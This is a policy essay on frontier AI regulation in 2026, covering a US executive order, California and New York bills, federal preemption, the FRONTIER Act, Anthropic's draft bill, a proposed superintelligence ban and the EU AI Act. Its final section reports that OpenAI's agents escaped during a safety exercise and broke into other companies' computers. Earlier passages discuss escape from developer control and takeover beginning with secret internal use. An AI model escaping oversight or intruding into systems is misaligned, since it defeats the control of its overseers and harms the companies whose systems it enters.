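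Although the order's approach is described as voluntary, it gives federal agencies specific duties. Ropes & Gray (2026) point to classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, and call the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Officials had until 1 August to design the review, and Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) add that the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Yet *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. Officials acted on a catastrophic risk without adopting the existential-risk framing. They treated it as a cybersecurity problem, which involves familiar adversaries and which existing agencies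 were ready to handle.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department banned foreign users from two Anthropic models. The ban relied on export control law and amounted to a license requirement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), laws about transferring sensitive technology had never before covered the mere use of an AI model. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* calls such improvised licensing far worse than a formal regulator. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had given no public explanation.

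Biden and Trump each relied on a national security law because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Biden, who spoke of peril, used his to collect information, while Trump, who spoke of dominance, used his to cut off access. The growth-first framing includes national strength, so its supporters also have a reason to control a model that looks like a weapon. But the June restriction depended on the user's nationality, which makes sense if the danger is that China might get hold of a model, but not if the danger is that a model might escape human control, since that risk is the same when the user is American.

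### What California and New York took out

State legislators have gone further than Congress, although each of their main bills lost its strongest provisions. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote both California bills. His SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

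Legislators weakened SB 1047 before it reached the governor. An early version would have created a state agency for frontier models, made false safety certifications perjury, and let the attorney general sue a careless company before anyone came to harm. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold companies responsible for disasters instead of prescribing methods. Legislators dropped the agency and the perjury clause and limited most lawsuits to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

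Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security, and that it might hold back useful innovation. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what it requires of companies, so Newsom's concern about innovation evidently influenced the text more than his objection to focusing on size.

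Newsom had asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, for advice, and they gave a better argument for the change. Their June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, partly because governments needed evidence before they could write good rules. SB 53 follows this advice closely. An intermediate draft also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

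New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model |
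| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the country's leading technology states. Companies often complain that they cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and New York responded to that complaint by lowering its requirements to California's level, without any federal law. But it kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and set up an office to oversee developers.

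SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in the existential-risk camp's terms, and its definition includes a model evading its developer's control. But each company writes its own safety plan and decides how much danger is acceptable. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, but not because the plan is weak. The fines are also small, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine per violation, in about ten minutes. Publishing the plans could matter more than the fines, because employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to a published plan.

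### Can Washington override the states?

Growth-first politicians have tried to stop such laws through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to delete the moratorium.

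That vote is weak evidence that almost nobody in Washington supports preemption, though it is often cited as proof. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted to delete it once it was clear that he had lost. A compromise had collapsed the day before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided that it would not adequately protect children or musicians whose voices AI can copy. The moratorium fell mainly because of concerns about present harms and states' rights, and fear of extinction played little part.

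Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A draft leaked in November 2025 had ridiculed the idea behind SB 53 as purely speculative. The signed order named only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, although Axios' *AI+ Government* expected the federal government to go after California's and New York's frontier AI laws first.

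By June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury (2026). Commerce's deadline to identify other burdensome laws had passed on 11 March with states still waiting for clarity, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move since the order. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). The group is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. A federal agency can sometimes override one, but only where Congress has given it authority over the subject.

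Congress has meanwhile moved from proposing preemption alone to offering federal rules in exchange for it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Some conservatives also objected. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

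As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and state laws remained in effect. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' victory to leave this patchwork in place for now, but thinks it could eventually lead to a federal standard.

### Three proposals for Congress

The main frontier safety bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after revising their draft. It has sponsors from both parties and is waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were preparing a possible rival in the Senate. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought theirs was the only bill with a chance before 2027.

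Two other proposals are further apart. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would be the strictest American AI law yet. The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to several congressional offices, which Politico published on 16 October. It puts into legal language a framework that Anthropic had published in June, and Quartz (2026) reports the framework's thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft's main terms, and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act.

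| | Sanders–Casar ban | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity; all advanced AI during a pause | Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for companies that have spent $1 billion or $10 billion on AI in three years and pass a revenue test | In the June framework, training with over 10²⁵ operations by a company with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending |
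| Who checks | A new cabinet-level agency | Independent auditors; for the largest companies, also evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model, and on what proof | Congress bans superintelligence in advance, with no proof that a particular system is dangerous | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
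| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison | A court order blocking the model; Hashim mentions no fines |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would be much stronger than any state law. Companies would have to publish safety plans that meet federal minimum standards and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The largest companies would also need a licensed evaluator, which would have to report at least every six months and examine even models used only inside the company. People who fear a takeover expect trouble to start with secret internal use.

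Each evaluator would have to judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. Although this is a safety bill, the test follows the growth-first side's preferred way of thinking. It also resembles the choice facing Jones's planner, but Congress would not specify the values needed to make the calculation.

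Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80,000 lives. At the official American value of $10 million a life, this comes to $800 billion, so the model fails. At the $750,000 that Chevalier inferred from spending on asteroid defense, it comes to $60 billion, and the model passes. Evaluators would also need to decide whether to count future generations. And a company would have good reason to forecast enormous benefits, since higher expected growth would justify more risk.

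By contrast, the commerce secretary's emergency power would allow the secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without weighing the model's benefits. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last at most 45 days. In urgent cases, the secretary could issue it without warning. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a fresh finding. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

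This power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that certain kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary could therefore use the power to stop a model early out of caution, or to act against a company the president dislikes.

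The bill would also limit that danger by making its emergency procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the June order against Anthropic, although an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

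Other clauses favor industry. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models will need only 10²⁵ operations in about two years, and the law would not cover its developer. Licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they had failed to foresee, which would remove one reason to be thorough.

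States would permanently lose the power to set their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. They could still protect children and regulate how employers and other businesses use AI. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it no longer has a three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

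#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic disappointed many of its usual allies because its draft fell so far short of its warnings. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

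The June framework named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control, and AI that speeds up its own development. The October draft from Amodei's company would let the government block a model only for the first three. Yet rapid self-improvement was the first reason Amodei gave in September for slowing down. Hashim credits the draft with other useful provisions on automated research and security.

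Anthropic can reasonably defend the role its draft bill gives the courts, since the government cut off Anthropic's two best models in June with no public explanation, and a judge might have prevented that. But this doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators, or why Commerce could never set standards for them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He wrote that the draft did not include everything the company wants, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to write into legislation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the draft.

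The episode is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic's warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, since the rules it drafted would be cheap for competitors to follow. The draft better fits a company that fears government interference in its own business, a motive growth-first advocates would recognize.

#### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar go furthest by proposing to ban artificial superintelligence, and they combine the existential-risk framing with left-wing populism. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders promises to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Axios reports that the announcement also cites the attack on Hugging Face, and questions how much support the bill will find. Sanders and Casar compare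 the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The law's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one because it includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. AI companies could argue for years about what counts as a broad range, and prosecutors could argue that some models already qualify. The lack of a clear test matters because people convicted under the law can be sentenced to 20 years in prison.

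The pause could also be short, because it would end once the new agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. A growth-first president could choose the agency's head, approve lenient rules and end the pause within months. The ban on superintelligence would remain, but the same agency would enforce it.

Any of the three proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

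### How Europe combines both framings

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes both framings in its first article. The stated aims are to improve the single market, promote the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation.

Different parts of the EU's AI Act address present harms, systemic risk and economic growth. The longest part covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and mainly addresses present harms. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Under that chapter, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which can include loss of human control. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. To support growth, the Act offers lighter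 rules for small companies, supervised "sandboxes" for testing new products, and exemptions for research and some open-source models.

When competitiveness became more urgent, European governments delayed protections against present harms first. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission argued that enforcing the rules on time would have brought costs and confusion because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a reasonable concern for businesses, but the delay means job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection.

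The Omnibus left the duties for the most powerful models on schedule. The most likely reason it treated these duties differently from the high-risk rules is that the high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the rules on systemic risk impose costs on a few companies, most of them American. The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people, so it was not purely deregulatory.

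Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so its power is broader on paper than anything in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A withdrawal would apply only in Europe, so the model could continue to run on servers in California.

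The attacks by AI agents may be the first test of these powers. Euronews reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its inquiries and had not opened a formal investigation, though one could begin before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

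Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise. If the exemption applies, the Commission could fine a company for a badly documented product but not for an experiment in which its agents broke into other companies' computers. European legislators wrote the exemption to protect innovation, when few of them expected a model to do serious damage before it reached the market.
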